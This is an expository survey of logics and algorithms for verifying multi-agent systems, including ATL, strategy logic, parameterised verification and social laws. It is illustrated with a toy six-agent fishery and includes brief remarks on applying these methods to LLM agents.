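Such formulas can distinguish systems that produce the same logs. For example, suppose two towns produce the same logs, but in one the agent can always choose between voting and stealing, while in the other some conversations leave it able only to steal. The formula "after every conversation, the agent can still vote" is true only in the first town.

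However, the path that makes an ∃ formula true may require every agent to cooperate. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman give the example of several processors that share memory. Engineers wanted to rule out states in which one processor is permanently blocked from a memory cell, so they wrote in CTL that it is always possible for the processor to eventually read and write the cell. That formula is true even if the processor gets access only when all the others help. The engineers needed the stronger claim that it can get access no matter what the others do.

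### What agents know

Whether an agent can keep the lake full may depend on what it can see. Epistemic logics add operators for knowledge. The model assigns each agent an observation in every state, and an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state that gives it the same observation.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses three operators for group knowledge. "Everyone knows" means each member knows the fact. Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled their observations. Common knowledge means everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

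Suppose the six fishers all know that the lake was full at the start of the month, but each sees only its own catch. If each takes 8 tonnes, 52 remain. No agent knows that at least 50 remain, because for all it can tell, the other five took 10 each and left 42. The six do have distributed knowledge of it, because they could work it out by adding up their catches. If one agent takes nothing, it knows that at least 50 remain, because the others cannot have taken more than 50, but the others still don't know. A public notice stating that at least 50 remain, which everyone sees everyone else reading, would make this common knowledge.

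An agent knows a fact in this sense if its observations rule out the fact being false. A language model may have all the relevant figures in its prompt and still fail to draw the conclusion, so a proof that agent 3 "knows" the lake is safe does not show that it will act accordingly.

### What a coalition can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, replaces CTL's ∀ and ∃ with an operator for each group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p means that coalition A can ensure that p is always true, whatever the agents outside A do. ∃ corresponds to the coalition of all agents, and ∀ to the empty coalition, which can ensure only what happens whatever the agents do.

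Alur and colleagues interpret these formulas in a concurrent game structure. The structure has a finite set of states, the basic predicates true in each state, the moves available to each agent in each state, and a function that takes a state and one move per agent and returns the next state. In the fishery with the cap, a state is the stock at the start of the month, each agent's moves are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the equation gives the next state.

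A strategy is a rule that gives an agent a move for every possible history. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p is true in a state if the members of A have strategies such that p is always true in every run in which they follow them. With a full lake, the opening claim becomes

⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G (left ≥ 50)

and agent 1's strategy is to take nothing, ever. A larger coalition can share the sacrifice. Two agents can ensure the same result while taking 10 tonnes a month between them, because the other four can take at most 40.

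Without the cap, any agent can try to take the whole lake. A coalition of five then cannot ensure that even one tonne remains, since the sixth may take everything, but all six together can.

To check an ATL formula, an algorithm works backwards from failure. Take ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G (stock > 0), the claim that agent 1 can keep the lake from ever emptying, with the cap in place. The stock at the start of a month is always an even number, so there are 50 non-empty states. The algorithm proceeds in rounds:

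1. It deletes every state from which the others could empty the lake this month even if agent 1 abstains, which removes all stocks up to 50 tonnes.
2. It deletes every state from which the others could force the lake into a state that it has already deleted, which removes 52 to 74 tonnes.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes.

After six rounds, only the full lake is left. With the lake at 98 tonnes, agent 1 can no longer save it alone, because five determined neighbours will eventually empty it.

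The answer therefore changes during a run. When all six agents take 10 tonnes a month, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80, then to 40, and then to zero. In the first month, one agent could save the lake by taking nothing from then on. Saving it would require two agents to do this in the second month and four in the third.

ATL can also describe exactly how a group can cause harm that no member could cause alone. Alur and colleagues call a condition a "collaborative invariant" for an agent if the others together can maintain it, so that the agent can't violate it on its own. They note that passing this test for every agent is necessary for the condition to hold in all runs, but not sufficient. In the capped fishery, for example, no fisher can bring the lake below 50 tonnes after a harvest if the other five cooperate to prevent it, but all six together can.

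The order of moves also matters. Suppose two agents choose at the same time between the north and south banks of the lake. Neither can guarantee or prevent a meeting. An agent that chooses after seeing the other's choice can do either. So failing to prove that a coalition can protect the lake does not prove that its opponents can destroy it.

An ATL formula can be true even if no agent uses the ability it describes. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G (left ≥ 50) is true at the start of the run in which all six take 10 tonnes and empty the lake, because agent 1 could have abstained. Good outcomes can also occur when nobody can guarantee them. In Borah's experiments with a shared pool of money, three agents had no way to protect the pool from a "king" who could take everything left, but with GPT-4o the pool survived all five runs.

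### Using an ability and merely keeping it

In ATL, each temporal operator must come directly after a coalition operator. ATL* removes this restriction, so that a coalition can have any LTL formula as its goal. The difference matters for requirements such as "the court can ensure that every complaint eventually gets a hearing". In ATL* this is

⟨⟨court⟩⟩ G (complaint → F hearing)

The closest ATL formula is ⟨⟨court⟩⟩ G (complaint → ⟨⟨court⟩⟩ F hearing), which means that the court can ensure that whenever there is a complaint, it can still hold a hearing. Suppose the court has money for only one hearing and residents may complain again after it. The ATL formula is true, because the court can always remain able to hold a hearing by never spending the money. The ATL* formula is false, because a complaint made after the one hearing will never get its own.

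Checking ATL* takes far more computation than checking ATL. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the first checker built for the full logic. The checker can also treat runs as finite, which suits a simulation like GovSim that stops after twelve months. Worst-case complexity is the same for finite runs, but the checks were much faster in the paper's tests.

### Naming strategies

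ATL and ATL* cannot refer back to a strategy. Each coalition operator means that some strategy exists, and the next operator does not keep that strategy. Defining an equilibrium requires referring back, because the definition compares what an agent gets from its current strategy with what it would get by switching while everyone else's strategies stay the same.

In strategy logic, formulas can refer to strategies by name. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) uses ∃x to mean "there is a strategy x", ∀y to mean "for every strategy y", and a separate operator to assign a named strategy to an agent. One can then state that strategies x₁ to x₆ form a Nash equilibrium: for each agent i and every strategy y, if agent i would reach its goal by switching to y while the others keep their strategies, then it already reaches its goal with xᵢ.

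Suppose each of the six capped fishers has the goal of catching at least one tonne every month, forever. If all of them always take 8 tonnes, the lake refills every month and everyone succeeds, so this is an equilibrium. If all of them always take 10, the lake collapses, but this is also an equilibrium because no agent can reach its goal by switching alone. An agent that switches must still catch at least one tonne a month, and the other five take 50, so the total is at least 51 and the lake still empties eventually. The agent could save the lake by catching nothing, but it would then fail its own goal.

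"Some equilibrium preserves the lake" is therefore true, while "every equilibrium preserves the lake" is false. Strategy logic can express both statements, and designers can use it to check mechanisms.

A Nash equilibrium covers only switches by one agent at a time. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, also covers switches by groups. A combination of strategies is in the core if no coalition can switch and make all its members better off, whatever the others do. The collapse is not in the core, because any two fishers could take 5 tonnes each, which leaves at least 50 tonnes in the lake even if the other four take 40. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) explains that ATL* can express the existence of a core outcome when goals are yes-or-no. A coalition whose members all miss their goals has a reason to switch exactly when it can ensure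 all of those goals, which an ordinary ATL* formula can state.

### Guaranteeing a long-run average

Najib mainly studies rates, which ATL* cannot express. He attaches numbers to states, such as an agent's latest catch or the number of crimes that day, and extends the coalition operator with minimum long-run averages for these numbers. A formula is true when coalition A has one strategy that satisfies a temporal requirement and keeps the averages at or above the given thresholds, whatever the other agents do.

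In the capped fishery, two agents can ensure that the lake never empties and that each catches 5 tonnes a month on average. They cannot ensure a higher average for both, because the lake grows by at most 50 tonnes a month and the other four agents may take 40. By the same reasoning, three agents can guarantee themselves an average of 6⅔ tonnes each, and all six can guarantee 8⅓. A single agent cannot guarantee itself any average catch above zero while also ensuring that the lake survives.

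It is important that a single strategy achieves both goals. In Najib's simplest example, an agent chooses once between two permanent states, one safe with no payment and the other unsafe with a payment of 1 per step. The agent can ensure either safety or an average payment of 1, but not both. Two separate formulas, one for each goal, wouldn't show the conflict because each would be true.

The logic can only require an average to be at least some value, so a limit on crime has to be stated with negative numbers. "At most 5 crimes a day on average" becomes "minus the daily number of crimes averages at least −5". If the running average of crimes never settles, the limit applies to the upper end of its long-run range, which is stricter than applying it to the lower end.

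These guarantees can depend on memory. In another of Najib's examples, two warehouse robots must keep serving two loading bays, while other traffic may block the aisle before each delivery. A delivery adds 4 points to its bay's score, and each blockage takes 1 point from each bay. By alternating between the bays, the robots can guarantee each bay an average of one third of a point per step, and no strategy can guarantee both bays more. But to alternate, they must remember which bay they served last.

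Some thresholds require unlimited memory. Suppose an agent must keep returning to the town hall forever but spend 100% of its time elsewhere in the long-run average. It can do this only if its absences grow longer without limit. An agent with finite memory eventually repeats itself, so it can reach 99% or 99.9% but not 100%.

The logic covers only one of the two hard versions of "the crime rate is low" that concern averages. It can bound the average of every run that a coalition's strategy allows, but not the expected rate over random runs, because Najib's model has no probabilities. It also assumes that every agent sees the whole state. Thresholds must be fixed numbers, so a formula cannot compare an agent's average under one strategy with its average under another. The usual way of writing the core in ATL* therefore does not carry over to averages, although Najib does not prove that no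 other way exists.

### Comparing runs, and acting without seeing

The coalition goals so far are conditions on single runs, but some goals compare runs. Suppose agent 3 wants to keep its vote secret. Then for every run of the town, there must be a second run with the same public events in which agent 3 votes the other way. The logic HyperATL* can state such goals because it extends ATL* with names for runs. For finite systems, an algorithm can check its formulas.

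Hyper strategy logic (HyperSL) has variables for both strategies and runs. As an example, Beutner and Finkbeiner use it to express that there is a strategy x with which agents 1 and 2 reach a goal at least as fast when both use it as when agent 2 switches to any other strategy. The formula compares two runs step by step, with a third agent using the same strategy in both.

Their main result connects such comparisons with hidden information. An agent that cannot see something must act the same way in any two histories that look the same to it. If a fisher sees only its own catches, it can't fish less in the months when others have fished more. Violations of this rule can only be found by comparing two runs that look identical to the agent but in which it acts differently, so "this strategy uses only what the agent can see" is a hyperproperty.

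Beutner and Finkbeiner use this to translate strategy logic with hidden information into HyperSL, by requiring the agent's actions to match for as long as its observations do. To translate in the other direction, they build a game that runs several copies of the system side by side, where each strategy can depend on only one copy. The translations cover formulas that do not nest claims about strategies inside temporal operators. Methods that work for special cases of one logic may now transfer to the other, but the translations do not make checking easier, since both logics are undecidable in general.

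### What checking costs

The computational complexity depends on the logic and on what the agents can see and remember. The table covers models given as a full list of states and transitions.

| Question | What the agents see | What they remember | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL formula | Everything | Everything | Polynomial time |
| ATL* formula | Everything | Everything | 2EXPTIME-complete |
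| ATL* with one guaranteed average | Everything | Everything | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic formula | Everything | Everything | Decidable, non-elementary |
| ATL formula | Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ATL* formula | Part of the state | Nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL formula, coalitions of one agent | Part of the state | Everything they saw | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL formula, larger coalitions | Part of the state | Everything they saw | Undecidable |

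Model checking ATL with full information takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. "2EXPTIME-complete" means that the time can grow doubly exponentially, like 2^(2ⁿ), and that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. For ATL*, this growth comes from the length of the formula, and with a fixed formula the time is still polynomial in the size of the model. "Non-elementary" is worse, because no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time. The two classes for agents without memory, Δ₂ᵖ and PSPACE, lie between polynomial and exponential time.

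Even the first row is less favourable than it looks, since models grow quickly. One equation and a cap describe the six-agent fishery, but the full list has 51 states and 11⁶ combinations of catches in each, or about 90 million transitions. With a seventh agent there are almost a billion. (An analyst would notice that only the total catch matters here, but towns are rarely so simple.)

He and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of model checking against the length of a compact description, which is the input that model-checking tools take. They prove that for agents that see only part of the state and have no memory, model checking is P^NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL*, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. This corrects an earlier result that put the problem in a class thought to be smaller. ATL is probably easier to check than ATL* when the model is listed in full, but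 the two are equally hard when it is described compactly. Strategy logic with knowledge operators is at least as hard.

"Can" has two possible meanings in these logics. An agent can objectively achieve a goal if it has a strategy that works from the actual state, and subjectively if the same strategy works from every state the agent considers possible. If the lake is full but agent 1 thinks it might hold only 80 tonnes, agent 1 can objectively keep at least 50 tonnes in it by abstaining. It can't do so subjectively, because from 80 tonnes the others could leave only 30. With compact descriptions, even questions about a single step are P^NEXP-complete in the subjective sense, but they can be answered in PSPACE in the objective sense.

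### Why hidden information with memory is so hard

Alur and colleagues stated in their original paper that model checking ATL is undecidable for coalitions whose members see only part of the system's state and remember everything they have seen, but they relied on a personal communication for this result. Dima and Ţiplea published a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Their proof turns any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a game in which two allies must keep the system out of an error state forever while a third agent chooses between branches.

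Each branch of the game stands for a cell on the machine's tape or for a link between two neighbouring cells. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell from the link beside it, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that link from the next cell. An agent must act the same way in histories that look the same to it, so agent 1's action at the first cell is also its action at the link. That action determines what agent 2 must do at the link, and therefore at the next cell. The allies can avoid the error state only by passing the machine's moves correctly from cell to cell. They therefore have a winning strategy if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

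Memory is essential because longer histories create more branches, which serve as additional tape. A single agent with hidden information is easier to analyse because we only need to track which states it could be in, and there are finitely many sets of states. Each of two allies must also consider what the other may have seen, what the other may think it has seen, and so on without limit.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again:

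- **Limited memory.** Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, shows that with a fixed limit on memory, checking costs no more in complexity terms than it does for agents with no memory. Requiring memory to be finite without setting a limit is not enough, and the problem remains undecidable for three or more agents.
- **Ranked observation.** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below it see. A chain of command would qualify if every supervisor could read all of its subordinates' logs.
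- **Coalitions of one agent.** A formula may then ask what agent 1 or agent 2 can ensure separately, but not what they can ensure together.

A language model with a fixed context window and no other storage has limited memory, so the first restriction arguably applies to it. But it has so many possible contexts that the problem is decidable only in principle.

### Equilibria when chance plays a part

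Some problems are undecidable even when agents have full information. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) study games in which moves can have random results and each agent tries to maximise the probability of reaching its own LTL goal. They ask whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which a given formula, such as "the lake never empties", is true with probability one. This is undecidable with three agents, even if they take turns and see every state. An earlier proof needed nine agents.

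Here too, the problem becomes decidable, and is in PSPACE, if each agent's memory is at most polynomial in the number of game states. Restricting agents to respond only to the states they have visited, and not to each other's actions, does not make it decidable.

An algorithm can check whether a given combination of strategies is an equilibrium in at most doubly exponential time. A designer could therefore test a specific proposal for how six fishers should behave, although no algorithm can determine for every such game whether a suitable proposal exists. The test requires each agent's strategy to be written as an explicit finite-state machine, and nobody has such a description of a language model.

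## Can an outcome be proved for any number of agents?

Checking a model with six agents doesn't prove that the result holds for seven. In the toy fishery, the 10-tonne limit always protects a full lake from up to five fishers, but six can empty it. An operator who doesn't know how many agents a town will have needs a proof that covers every population size. Computer scientists call the problem of finding such a proof parameterised verification.

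When the number of agents is fixed, the system usually has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search can in principle determine whether the outcome holds. But no finite number of searches covers every number of agents, and Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether some number of agents will reach a given state. The agents are arranged in a row, and each represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape. An agent remembers the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, what state the machine is in. It exchanges messages only with its two neighbours. If the machine accepts its input, it has used a finite number of cells, so a long enough row of agents will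 reach the accepting state. If the machine never accepts, no row will. An algorithm that could tell whether a row of some length ever reaches that state could therefore tell whether any Turing machine accepts its input, which is impossible.

The agents in this proof are very simple, but each needs an identity. Agent 7, for example, must be able to identify agent 8 as its neighbour. Esparza's survey covers agents that have no identities and all run the same program, called a template. Many questions about such agents are decidable.

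### Replacing names with counts

Suppose every agent in a town starts as a candidate for mayor. Any candidate may announce that it is the mayor. Every other candidate hears this and becomes a resident. Since the agents have no names, the numbers of candidates, mayors and residents describe the town completely. A town of n agents starts at (n, 0, 0), and the first announcement takes it to (0, 1, n − 1).

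To prove that no town ever has two mayors, whatever n is, an algorithm can work backwards from the bad states:

1. It starts with (0, 2, 0), which stands for every state with at least two mayors and any number of candidates and residents.
2. It looks for states that lead there in one step. An announcement can create a second mayor only if the town already has a mayor and at least one candidate, so the algorithm adds (1, 1, 0) and every state with at least that many agents in each role.
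3. It looks for states that lead to (1, 1, 0) or anything larger. There are none, because no candidates remain after an announcement, so the search ends.

The algorithm needed only two triples of numbers to represent the infinitely many dangerous states it collected. A town with n candidates and no mayor is not among those states, so no town of any size can have two mayors.

Esparza explains why this search always ends for agents that communicate by broadcast. Adding agents to a state never prevents a step that was possible without them, so in each round, a finite list of smallest states describes the dangerous set. A theorem about such sets guarantees that the search eventually finds nothing new. In the worst case, however, the search time grows faster than any function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

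Weaker communication makes the problem easier. If the agents instead share a memory that one of them can lock while using it, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory an algorithm needs to solve it can grow exponentially, but no faster. An unlimited number of agents can be easier to analyse than a fixed number. Two copies of a program that uses a stack as its memory can simulate any computer by communicating through one shared register, so no algorithm can always decide whether one of them ever writes a given value. This becomes decidable if there may be any number of copies.

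Some methods record only whether a role is occupied, rather than how many agents occupy it, which makes the model finite. In the mayor example, this would lose the essential distinction between a town with one mayor and a town with two. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2024) identifies classes of systems for which the coarser record is still exact.

### When a large enough sample settles the matter

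Another approach is to find a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which nothing new can happen. In the toy fishery, six is a cutoff for whether the agents can empty a full lake. Six agents can do it, and so can any larger group, because the extra agents may take nothing. An analyst who finds a cutoff only has to check group sizes up to it, but many systems have no cutoff.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, use a similar idea to define emergence. A property is emergent if there is some threshold t such that it holds in every swarm of t or more agents, whether or not it holds in smaller ones. For their model of robot swarms, an algorithm can always correctly determine whether a given property is emergent.

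The robots in this model move around a finite grid and react to the actions of nearby robots. Each can detect which actions its neighbours take, but not how many neighbours take them. An extra robot can therefore copy another one without changing what anyone else does, so a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can. The procedure has four steps:

1. It builds a finite model that follows the few robots mentioned in the formula exactly. For all the others, it records only which states are occupied.
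2. It lists the possible behaviours of this model and cuts off each loop once further repetitions can't affect the formula.
3. It counts how many robots are needed to produce all the remaining behaviours. Every swarm of at least that size gives the same answer for the formula.
4. It checks one swarm of that size with an ordinary model checker.

The formula must therefore hold in all large swarms or fail in all of them. No formula in this model can express "the robots can split into pairs with nobody left over", because that is true only when the number of robots is even, however large the swarm.

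Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply the procedure to a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, which is meant to gather robots into a group. They use a 5 by 5 grid and check whether every robot knows that it will eventually become permanently connected to all the others. The calculated threshold is 16, and the property fails for 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm, which no number of simulations could establish. However, the formula requires success in every run, so the robots may still gather in some runs.

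The failure is also unsurprising given the example chosen. In the Beta algorithm, a robot turns back when it loses contact with another robot that fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect. The example sets β to zero, so under the rule as printed, the robots never turn back, because the number of neighbours can't be below zero.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) searches backwards from the bad states, as in the mayor example, and doesn't use cutoffs. In its main scenario, an unknown number of robots attack a position that they can reach through either of two waypoints. A cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other, and each shot destroys at least one robot there. A lone robot cannot get past the best defence, but two that go to the same waypoint may get through, because a shot may hit only one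 of them. The search may run forever on some systems, but the paper gives a condition on how the rules are written that guarantees an answer.

### Agents that join and leave

The proof about mayors covers only the case where all the agents are present from the start. If a newcomer arrives as a candidate after the election, the town has one mayor and one candidate. This is one of the dangerous states the search found, and the newcomer can make itself a second mayor. The town can prevent this by requiring a sitting mayor to step down on hearing an announcement.

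Kouvaros and colleagues, who proved that checking open systems is undecidable in general, also found a way to turn the question into one about systems with a fixed population. They give each agent two extra states, "waiting" before it joins and "dead" after it leaves. If only finitely many agents join during a run, a large enough fixed population can reproduce the run exactly. A property proved for every fixed population therefore also holds for such an open system. The method does not cover systems that new agents keep joining forever, but it does allow an agent to become inactive and return any number of times.

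Parameterised verification is undecidable in general, so this translation alone does not make the problem decidable. Kouvaros and colleagues define a class of collective systems, in which an agent's next state depends on which actions occur but not on who performs them or how many agents do. The procedure for swarms applies to this class, so it can always decide whether an open collective system satisfies a formula of their logic.

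Many familiar requirements fall outside this class. The tunnel with room for one train does, because the controller has to tell one train entering from two. The toy fishery also falls outside the class, because within it one catch of 10 tonnes would have the same effect on the lake as six catches of 10 tonnes.

Kouvaros and colleagues have a partial procedure for systems in which only one kind of action happens at a time, including the tunnel. It first tries existing methods for fixed populations, then looks for a cutoff. Any answer it gives is correct, but it may not give one. For the tunnel, it used a model with only 45 reachable states and showed that no two trains are ever in the tunnel together, however many arrive. It also showed that a red light may never turn green again, because a train that leaves the system while inside the tunnel never reports that it has come out. This failure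 could not occur with a fixed set of trains.

Agents may also create other agents. *Model-checking parametric lock-sharing systems against regular constraints* (Mascle, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2023) studies programs that start new programs and coordinate using locks. Checking such programs is undecidable in general, but decidable if locks are nested, meaning each program first releases the lock it acquired most recently.

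Verification is also decidable in some cases for collective outcomes that spread from agent to agent. In *On the Formal Verification of Diffusion Phenomena in Open Dynamic Agent Networks*, Belardinelli and Grossi (2015) express properties of epidemics and rumours in a temporal logic that can refer to "all agents" and "some agent". Agents may join, leave and change whom they are linked to. Under certain conditions, a finite model gives the same answers as the infinite one. This relies on the fact that renaming the agents does not change how the system behaves.

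### How many agents can hold out against how many others?

To analyse the fishery for any number of agents, a method has to add up catches. De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, make this possible by letting each step depend on how many agents choose each action. If x₁ agents take one tonne, x₂ take two and so on, then

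total catch = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + 10x₁₀

From a stock of 80 tonnes, for example, the next stock is 40 exactly when this sum is 60. Such conditions belong to Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication of one variable by another. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this theory is true. The fishery then needs only 51 states for any number of agents, whereas listing each agent's choice separately took about 90 million transitions for six agents.

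Their logic extends ATL, but its formulas refer to numbers of agents instead of named coalitions. A formula can state that n agents under an operator's control can ensure a goal against at most m others, even if the numbers of agents present change at every step. Both n and m can be fixed numbers or variables, so a formula can also begin "for every m there is an n".

In the capped fishery, the operator's agents can keep a full lake from ever emptying if there are at most five others. Against six, no number of controlled agents is enough, because the best they can do is not fish. If any agent may instead release 5 tonnes of farmed fish, and releases offset catches in the same month, then 2m − 10 controlled agents are enough against m others, for any m above five. For example, eight others can take 80 tonnes and six controlled agents can release 30, which leaves 50 tonnes to double. The statement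 "for every number m of others, there is a number n of controlled agents that can save the lake" is therefore false in the first fishery and true in the second.

De Masellis and Goranko give a model-checking algorithm for systems with finitely many states. The agents in their model have no individual states, so the model can't directly represent a town where each agent has its own credits and energy. The agents also have to be interchangeable, apart from whether the operator controls them.

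### Can the rules predict the outcome?

Physicists and mathematicians have studied a similar question about cellular automata. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is an infinite row of cells, each in one of finitely many states. At each step, all cells update at once by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The limit set describes the automaton's possible long-run behavior. It consists of all arrangements of the whole row that can occur after any number of steps, however large.

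Kari (1994) proved in *Rice's theorem for the limit sets of cellular automata* that every nontrivial property of limit sets is undecidable. A cellular automaton's limit set contains the configurations that can still occur after any number of steps, and a property is nontrivial if some limit sets have it and others don't. For example, if one of the states represents a theft, no algorithm can determine for every rule whether thefts may still occur arbitrarily late.

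*Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) extends the result to cells with only two states. The one exception is that an algorithm can decide whether every arrangement may occur arbitrarily late. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton always dies out, meaning that all its cells end up in the same blank state. Guillon and Richard build a larger automaton that runs the given one alongside hidden patterns. If the given automaton dies out, the hidden patterns vanish. If it can survive, they can reappear arbitrarily late and so belong to the limit set. An algorithm for any other nontrivial property could tell these two cases apart and so decide whether the given automaton dies out, which is impossible.

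Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, proves the same result even for a version of the limit set designed to leave out atypical behaviour.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for every rule, but many particular rules are easy to analyse. Because people rarely want to know everything about a large system, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005) asked whether a simpler automaton could predict the large-scale behaviour of a complicated one in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They group neighbouring cells into blocks and keep only part of the information about each block. The simpler automaton is valid if running the original for several steps and then simplifying the result always gives the same state as simplifying first and then running the simpler automaton for one step.

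One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is a model of single-lane traffic. Each cell is either empty or holds a car, and a car moves forward if the next cell is empty. They group the cells in pairs and record only how many cars each pair holds. From these counts they can calculate the counts two steps later, without knowing which cell of a pair holds the car. The resulting automaton is simpler but still shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed.

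They found at least one valid simplification for 240 of the 256 simplest rules, and suspect that only limited computing power kept them from finding one for the other 16. The 240 include rule 110, which can simulate any computer, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. But the clearest prediction they obtained for rule 110 is trivial. The pattern 01010 can be present at the start but never appears afterwards, because the rule never produces it. They found a more informative case in another automaton that can simulate any computer, where a simpler rule correctly predicts some structures that persist.

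Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the system determines which simplifications are valid, and an observer can choose only among those. Someone who wants to predict a crime rate can't assume that the rate is a valid simplification. In the toy fishery, if the total catch depended only on the stock, the current stock would be enough to predict next month's. If the catch also depended on which agents had quarrelled, two lakes with the same stock could have different futures, and predicting them would require a record of the quarrels.

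### Can a template stand for a language model?

The undecidability results in this section limit what an algorithm can prove about a property, but they don't prevent a formula from expressing it. For agents that run on language models, the harder question is whether the template used in a proof describes them.

Copies of one model with the same prompt start out identical but differ once their conversations differ. An exact template would have to cover every possible context and would be far too large to use. Mixed populations are less of a problem, because most of these methods extend to a finite number of templates.

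An analyst can avoid describing the language model's behavior by representing each agent with a permissive template, which allows any available action at any time. The template covers everything an LLM agent could do with those actions, so a safety property proved for any number of permissive agents also holds for any number of LLM agents. This requires that the LLM agents have no other actions, so the result does not cover agents that can invent new ones.

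But such a proof can only establish what the rules alone guarantee. GPT-4o agents preserved Borah's shared pool with a "king", but a proof that the pool must survive would fail, because a permissive template includes runs in which the king takes everything. The template also can't establish that agents ever do anything useful, since it allows them to do nothing forever. A narrower template could support stronger conclusions, but the analyst would have to assume that the models behave as it describes. Testing can support that assumption but can't prove it.

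Making each agent more complex does not always make verification harder. Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar (2013) study one leader and any number of identical contributors that communicate through a shared register. Checking safety is coNP-complete when all of them are finite-state machines, which is far easier than the broadcast problem. It remains coNP-complete when each is a Turing machine, if each uses the register only a limited number of times. This suggests that limiting how agents communicate could help more than simplifying the agents. But the register holds only values from a fixed, finite range, while LLM agents usually exchange free text. The analyst also needs an exact description of the program that each agent runs.

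## Can rules for each agent be derived from a goal for the whole?

Verification checks whether a finished system meets a goal, but a designer often has a goal for the whole system and no rules yet for the individual agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed solving this problem with social laws, which are restrictions that every agent obeys and can rely on all the others to obey. Their simplest example is a rule that robots keep to the right of a path. If all the robots follow it, they avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation, and each robot's programmer still chooses its route.

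### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out the idea on an n-by-n grid, where robots receive new destinations at random times. Two robots in the same cell count as a collision.

One proposed law for robots without sensors makes every robot move constantly along one fixed loop through all the cells. The robots all advance together, so their spacing along the loop never changes and they never collide. Every robot can reach any destination, but may have to go round almost the entire grid first. On a 100 by 100 grid, a trip to a neighbouring cell can take nearly 10,000 steps.

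A better law requires robots that can see the cells next to them. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Inside each block, the robots follow a fixed pattern of moves and waits. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur and that, if there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes up to about three times as long. The proof holds for any destinations, so the designer does not need to know the robots' goals.

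Another of their laws works on more crowded grids and needs no sensors. It guarantees that a robot can reach any one destination within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100 by 100 grid. But it gives robots less choice of route, and a robot with several destinations may need several circuits to visit them all.

### Finding a law automatically

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand, but they also asked whether a computer could find them. In their general model, a social law is a list of bans, each of which forbids one action in every state that meets some condition. The designer chooses a set of important states. A law is useful if each agent has a plan for getting from any of these states to any other that works whatever the other agents do within the law. Bans make the other agents more predictable, but they also leave each agent with fewer options. For example, a ban on all movement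 would prevent every collision, but no agent could get from one important state to another.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a lawmaking problem. The puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause in a list true, such as "x or y or not z". For each clause, an agent has to pass a gate. At the gate for this clause, it can use the action "x", "y" or "not z", but each works only if the law bans its opposite. A law that lets the agent through every gate therefore gives a consistent set of truth values that makes every clause true, so finding the law is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

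The problem becomes easier for agents with a modular structure. A robot's state, for example, may consist of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, with only a few laws affecting each. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that a computer can then find a useful law in polynomial time. The designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts, as long as the agents' abilities stay the same. In an open-ended environment, the designer could have to repeat the search when agents gain a new tool.

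### Laws for a collective goal

A useful law in this sense serves the agents' individual goals. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) extended the idea to any goal that a designer can write in ATL, the logic of what coalitions can ensure. A law is effective if the model satisfies the goal formula after the designer deletes the banned moves. Checking a given law is ordinary ATL model checking, but deciding whether any effective law exists is again NP-complete.

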